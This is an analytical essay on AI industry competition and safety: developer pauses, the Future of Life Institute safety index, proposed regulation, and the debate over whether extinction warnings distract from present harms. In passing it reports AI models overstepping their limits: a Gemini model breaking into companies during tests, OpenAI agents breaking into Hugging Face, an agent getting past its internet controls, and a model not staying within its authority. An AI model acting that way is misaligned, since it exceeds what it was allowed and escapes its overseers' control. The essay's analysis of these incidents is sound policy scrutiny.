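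OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" on safety when it launched GPT-4o, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It ran the tests, and it had not promised to spend any particular amount of time on them. There is also no sign that GPT-4o could have escaped human control. Competition probably explains the launch date, so it could plausibly have made the testing worse. Showing that it did would require records of a test that staff considered necessary and managers dropped to meet the date.

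Google was slow to report a more serious incident. In May 2026 its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU reports no explanation from Google for the delay. An earlier disclosure might have warned OpenAI before its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But companies have many reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, including the risk of lawsuits, so the delay doesn't show that Google had a competitive motive.

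In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. thezvi thinks the companies are doing something useful but not giving the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If so, competition plausibly weakened this safeguard, since companies keep such information secret mainly from their rivals. But security is another reason to limit access, because each additional person who can see a model's design gives thieves another way to steal it.

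The access is still worth having. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public would have been unlikely to learn this from a product launch.

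### The summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest public comparison of what developers do about safety. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The area most relevant to superintelligence, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, technical safety research, and support for outside research.

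| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The best grade any company received for existential safety was a D+. The institute's own summary states that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but misleadingly generous. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the reliance on examining a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

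The institute is not neutral. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, and argued that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe is itself a risk.

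These biases affect the grades less than they might, because two indicators out of 37 can't turn a good record into a failing one. The reviewers' opinions matter more, because they graded against an absolute standard without fixed weights. A reviewer who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence could reasonably fail every company, while one who thinks superintelligence is decades away might give a B for the same evidence.

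The index relies mainly on public documents and what companies chose to disclose. Reviewers can tell from these whether a company has published a safety framework, whether the framework includes measurable thresholds, and whether the company has weakened a promise. They can't see whether staff follow the framework in practice. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, assess how well they protect their models from theft, or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one.

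The four companies that did not return the survey finished in the bottom four places. They may be less safe and have had little to report, or they may have lost marks for work that outsiders couldn't see. In either case, a low grade doesn't show that competition caused the weakness, so the index is better evidence of too little effort than of cut corners.

The reviewers used evidence from before 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the developers' responses to it. One of their recommendations, made before the break-in, was that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before it did so widely. The break-in mainly involved an internal model, which supports that advice.

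### Pauses, delays and a withheld model

The best evidence against the accusation of cutting corners came in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly slowed their own work:

| Date | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training aimed at releasing its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Anthropic halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
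| September | OpenAI paused other training and all use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training got past its internet controls |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authority |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
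| November | Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most striking, because the company had a finished model and customers waiting for it. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. The delay was short, though. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi describes as the latest frontier model. If OpenAI fixed the problem in those two months, withholding the earlier version worked as a safety process should, but the release of a successor doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed it.

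Anthropic's November delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. The company had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft before training its next generation of models. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

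Anthropic in effect held back training until the safeguards were good enough, as its old pledge would have required. But now the company decides what counts as good enough, and it can change its mind without breaking a promise.

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so Amodei can fairly call the delay substantial in a close race. It has a much smaller effect on how much progress a company makes in a year. At twice last year's pace, a company that lost all six weeks of work would still make almost 1.8 times last year's progress. In practice it would lose less, because work on existing models continues during the delay.

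OpenAI's published scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining suggest how much work other than pretraining can achieve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining, which taught models to reason through problems. Pretraining has started to matter more again since GPT-5.3, so delaying it would have some effect, but developers could still improve their models a lot in other ways.

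The pause in general releases is also harder to interpret than it sounds. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, but also that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the November delay was just for show. Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its computers for later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could provide better evidence by publishing the original training schedule and how the company used its computing power during the six weeks. Until someone publishes this, the delay is a public commitment that plausibly set Anthropic back, but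 outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Whether the pauses refute the race argument

Some developers have paused while their rivals continued, which refutes the crudest version of the race argument, that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. Most of the pauses are compatible with the more careful version, that developers take less care than they would without competition.

In the earlier example of two companies racing for a $100 billion prize, a company with a careful rival did better by being careful too, unless carelessness would raise its chance of winning from 50% to at least 55%. A short pause could easily lower its chance of winning by less than those five percentage points. If an incident convinced the company that carelessness carried a 20% chance of disaster rather than 10%, the threshold would rise from 55% to about 62%. Pausing after an accident can therefore be in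 a company's financial interest, even if it ignores the danger to everyone else.

The shelving and each of the first three pauses came after the developer had seen something go wrong. This supports Carlsmith's expectation that developers would respond to smaller failures, but it doesn't show that competition had no effect before the accidents. OpenAI, for example, did not stop its training when staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

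Anthropic's November delay is the hardest case for the race argument to explain, because it followed no incident and the company acted alone. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, guessed that Anthropic felt able to slow down because Chinese developers were falling behind and OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If he was right, the delay fits race models, which predict that a leader will slow down when its lead grows. His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since Amodei gives no such reason and Dearnaley had no inside information.

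The companies' requests are better evidence, because the companies openly say that acting alone would put them at a disadvantage. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that worsens the risks. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first of these. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice it.

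According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and adopted the commitment on evaluators. But evaluators do not slow a company down much. The Future of Life Institute found that earlier offers by the two companies to slow or pause all depended on several well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first.

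Anthropic's own rule is also less strict than the law it wants. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If he thinks it takes two or three months to study a model, fear of losing ground to competitors is a plausible reason for his own company to wait only two weeks. The company may also want to try a short delay before it commits itself to a long one.

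OpenAI made a similar request in late November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's scale, where lower is better. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70. But according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify which milestone developers would have to reach before crossing a limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

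A limit on this score alone would have missed nearly three years of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is presumably why Pachocki also mentions other measurements. He acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, that kind of information by itself makes the race more dangerous, so publishing it helps only if developers also use it to agree on limits.

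Competition can also raise standards. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually take an interest. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI, for example, quickly followed another company in adopting embedded evaluators. This kind of competition works best for practices that recruits and journalists can see and that take little time. But thezvi points out that a developer has to stay near the front of AI development to have this influence, which speeds up the race for everyone.

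Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. That makes this promise weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, because nobody outside the company could tell when Anthropic was obliged to stop.

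### The charge of entrenchment

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving too slowly for the technology, and Anthropic proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency with the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Amodei's November essay also proposed risk assessments before internal training, a required wait before new models help build their successors, and limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities.

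If competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, a developer that wants to be careful has reason to ask the government to impose the same duties on its rivals. But a developer that wants to keep rivals out might ask for the same thing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules suited to developers with large legal teams let established companies set the terms and shut out newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone.

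Anthropic's proposal answers part of Le Pogam's complaint, because it would exempt most start-ups. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The burden would fall hardest on a challenger that had just crossed these thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one.

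Limits on pace would not obviously protect the leader. Under a common limit like the one Pachocki suggests, the leading developer reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would hold back the leader more than its followers. The restrictions on China would more clearly benefit American companies. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. He says this would give American developers room to be careful, but it would also weaken their foreign competitors. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accusing Amodei of trying to create "regulatory monopolies".

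Other parts of the November essay fit badly with a plan for entrenchment. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single weak national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

Some readers also dismissed the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's stock market debut, which took place on 19 November and raised $81 billion. The company announced the training delay eleven days after the sale, which weakens the idea that the safety campaign was only a way to sell shares, although a critic could ask why buyers weren't told sooner. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so there was no sign that investors objected to the delay, though one day's trading can't show that they reward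 caution.

Some of the proposed rules would plausibly help the companies that proposed them, but no one has shown that this is their purpose. Legislators can keep the compulsory tests and drop or rewrite whatever protects incumbents without settling the question of motive. A legal duty to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready would also apply to Anthropic, which is no longer bound by its own promise to do so.

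## Testing the claim that the risk gets too much attention

Some of the AI companies' harshest critics think the public hears far too much about superintelligence. They argue that talk of it draws attention, money and legislation away from harms AI already causes, and that the companies benefit from this.

### The case against the warnings

Timnit Gebru, known for research on racial and social bias in AI, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies how AI affects society. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of leading AI companies of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She says they also lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

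Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that cigarette makers in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives talk about a future catastrophe. He argues that this talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they build. It can also shift the blame away from them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", because people discuss what a machine might decide to do rather than what its makers are choosing to do.

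In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) gives an academic version of the argument. He concludes that observable risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, are "urgent yet neglected", while speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, dominate discussion.

Suppose a regulator assigns three of its five AI specialists to superintelligence. That leaves two to investigate software that unfairly rejects job applicants, a harm they could prove and correct this year. If the danger from superintelligence is imaginary, the other three are wasting their time. Many researchers have priorities similar to the critics', since only 3.4% of those in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

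The charge combines a claim about attention, a claim about resources and a claim about motives. Each needs its own evidence.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

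Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
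|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if no effect were real. After they adjusted for this, the fall just missed statistical significance. Of the changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant.

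The June experiment was larger and found no fall. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Weighted equally, the two experiments show an average fall of about 0.15 points, so any distraction of this kind is small. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

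That is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs. But each participant read only five headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also let participants give every risk a nine, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank the risks in the earlier experiments, which is closer to an editor's choice, but their main results come from the separate ratings.

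*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, even if members of the public still worry about them.

A count of news stories or hearings could test this, but it would have to distinguish shares from totals. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, including 40 about present harms. After a scare about extinction, it runs 200, including 60 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number has risen by 50%. The Contrarian, despite its complaints, says the alarm of September 2026 led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. If so, total attention grew, though that doesn't show whether hearings on discrimination became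 more or less common.

### Whether money and law follow

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed to AI safety research. It argues that such efforts help put superintelligence ahead of issues like corporate accountability. The sum is large, but it doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. The same funder supports global health and farm animal welfare, so an extra alignment grant may take money from malaria nets rather than from an audit of hiring software.

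Funding for work on present harms has also grown. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, pledged $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, workers, education and culture. That is $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Critics can reasonably object to the imbalance. But the pledge came after two years of prominent warnings about extinction, so those warnings did not stop foundations from funding other concerns.

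El Louadi's evidence of misallocation is weaker. He cites annual spending on AI research and development, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, but most of that money pays for building AI rather than preventing it from taking over. He also blurs the line between observed and speculative harm by counting 300 million jobs "at risk" as an observable harm, although that figure is a forecast.

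His point about tractability is better. He rates it as near zero for misaligned superintelligence and thinks nobody can design rules for a system that doesn't exist. If he is right, the risk is not neglected, however severe it is. But he also credits standard techniques with reducing catastrophic failures in existing models "by orders of magnitude". That suggests researchers can make some progress before a superintelligence exists.

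Britain is the clearest case of a government replacing one concern with another. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias, a present harm, or on freedom of speech. But it also announced a new team at the institute to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse, so some of the attention went to other present harms.

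An American case points the other way. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models. But the order also led to rules requiring federal agencies to check whether the AI they used discriminated against people. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as part of a push for deregulation, both sets of protections lost its support.

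Europe's record is harder to interpret. Kayser-Bril notes that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the 2023 warning about extinction and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Its powers over the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2026. The Commission justified the postponement by citing late technical standards and the burden on business, although the timing looks like a trade of protection from present harms for oversight of the most capable models. The amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery, which is a present harm.

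The two kinds of work may even support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For example, a pandemic becomes harder to stop if AI-generated misinformation leads people to distrust health authorities, so reducing that misinformation helps with both problems.

### Warnings as advertising

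When a company warns that its product may become uncontrollably powerful, it also tells investors and customers that the product is powerful. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. He also predicted that AI could become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That prediction could also serve as advertising.

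Companies may also find distant dangers more convenient. A 2023 essay in Undark argues that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than dealing with the harms a company is already causing. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, recalls an earlier alarm, when OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release. GPT-2 now looks primitive, but OpenAI's stated concern in 2019 was misuse such as fake news, so the episode is better evidence of overcaution than of false predictions about extinction.

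*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls the fear of superintelligence "the narrative of Big Tech". It quotes a book by Bender and Hanna that describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that its development is inevitable and that it will be powerful. That description fits some company executives well but fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute poorly, because the institute campaigns for a worldwide halt, which makes sense only if development is not inevitable.

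Many of the warnings come from people who wouldn't profit from selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors, and both signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, a product several companies are trying to build. Academics also have an interest in research grants and public attention, but these don't depend on OpenAI's market share.

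The order of events is also a problem for the marketing explanation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the rush of investment and the fear of extinction, in which case the two would have risen together even if fear had attracted no money. I. J. Good's warnings also came decades before there were any AI companies to promote.

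### Whether the companies want favourable rules

Critics make two versions of the regulatory charge. Gebru thinks the companies want to avoid binding rules, while Hooker thinks calls for a slowdown would let a few large companies set the pace for everyone else. A company could pursue these aims at different times, but if it opposed a law, it is less likely to have wanted that law as a way to burden its competitors.

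OpenAI's record gives Gebru some support. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. Anthropic offered cautious approval only after legislators had softened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' response is evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole wanted such laws to shut out competitors, because companies that talked about catastrophe mainly to obtain laws should have welcomed the bill. It is consistent with Gebru's claim that companies talk about danger while resisting obligations.

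By the time Gebru spoke, on 1 October 2026, the record was more mixed. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had just signed the voluntary White House accord. Their later proposals for binding rules fit her account less well, although a company can call for a law publicly while working privately to weaken it. Drafts, amendments and lobbying disclosures would be better evidence of what the companies want than their speeches.

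### Resignations as evidence

A person who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public is probably sincere. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Robert O'Callahan later left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought the technology was already advancing too quickly.

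*The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published by the conservative news site Townhall, questions Coxon's independence. It says he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months and had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. Well-known campaigners also shared his announcement within minutes. Coxon denied working with any third party, and Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves his claims.

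Coxon's short stay at Anthropic matters if he is a witness to what happened there. It matters less to his claim that people building AI sincerely fear it, since he had also spent years at OpenAI. But even if their fear is sincere, knowing how to train a model doesn't make them good at predicting human extinction. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed people who make the technology must know best.

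Researchers who resign are also a biased sample. If 10 of 5,000 researchers resign in protest, reporters will interview the 10. The other 4,990 may disagree with them, need the salary, or believe they can do more good by staying. A resignation is therefore stronger evidence when the person discloses something others can check, such as an abandoned safety test. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that news of Coxon's resignation spread so widely partly because the Hugging Face break-in and other events had already made people uneasy, and partly because "fear sells". The wide coverage is therefore only weak evidence that Coxon's claims were well supported.

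thezvi argues that the companies can't be using extinction as marketing, because they discourage their own employees from talking about it. That is a reasonable point but not a decisive one. A company might want its chief executive to give a polished warning and still not want engineers to describe specific failures.

### Why a motive does not settle whether a claim is true

A vaccine manufacturer profits when people fear a disease, which is a reason to give its claims about the disease less weight. But the profit isn't evidence that the disease is harmless, so people judge how deadly it is from hospital records, not the manufacturer's accounts.

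Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and then hears a warning from an expert who would be three times as likely to give it if the danger were real. Their estimate should rise to about 14%. If the warning came from a company that would issue it whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%. Learning that a company had a motive to do this is therefore a reason to undo any increase the warning caused, but not to lower the estimate below 5%.

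The same standard applies to people who dismiss the danger. Hooker runs an AI company, Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Bender and colleagues recommend their own book. Disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave very few participants on either side. The case for concern depends much more on reasoning about how AI systems pursue goals, and on evidence such as the records from the Hugging Face break-in, than on whether Dario Amodei or Altman is sincere.

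### Measures that serve both concerns

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Several policies don't require that choice. An opinion article on ITWeb, sceptical of superintelligence, calls for independent testing, incident reporting and penalties for preventable failures. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the theorem about power-seeking, asked a Senate hearing for rapid incident reports, whistleblower protection and liability. DAIR, in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, asks regulators to focus on transparency and accountability.

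Whether such a law serves both groups depends on which harms it covers. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to infrastructure, so it can cover discrimination. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring system could harm thousands of people and still fall far short of that threshold.

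Outside audits are similar. One auditor may need to compare a model's decisions about men and women, while another tests whether it tries to get around its controls. Both need a legal right to see the developer's records, and employees who can talk to them without being punished. They also need different skills, so a law that grants access but pays for only one kind of specialist would recreate the problem of the five-person regulator.

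Other measures involve trade-offs. Grant money spent on research into controlling future systems can't also pay for a study of hiring software. A pause in training might reduce the risk of losing control, but it could help the companies with the best models keep their lead.

The conflict is especially clear when a developer considers publishing a model so that anyone can download and modify it. Publication lets universities and small companies study and use the model without the developer's permission, which reduces the concentration of power that LeCun and Hooker worry about. But nobody can recall a published model if it later proves dangerous. Hooker adds that capable models are already in circulation, so stopping new development would not remove them.
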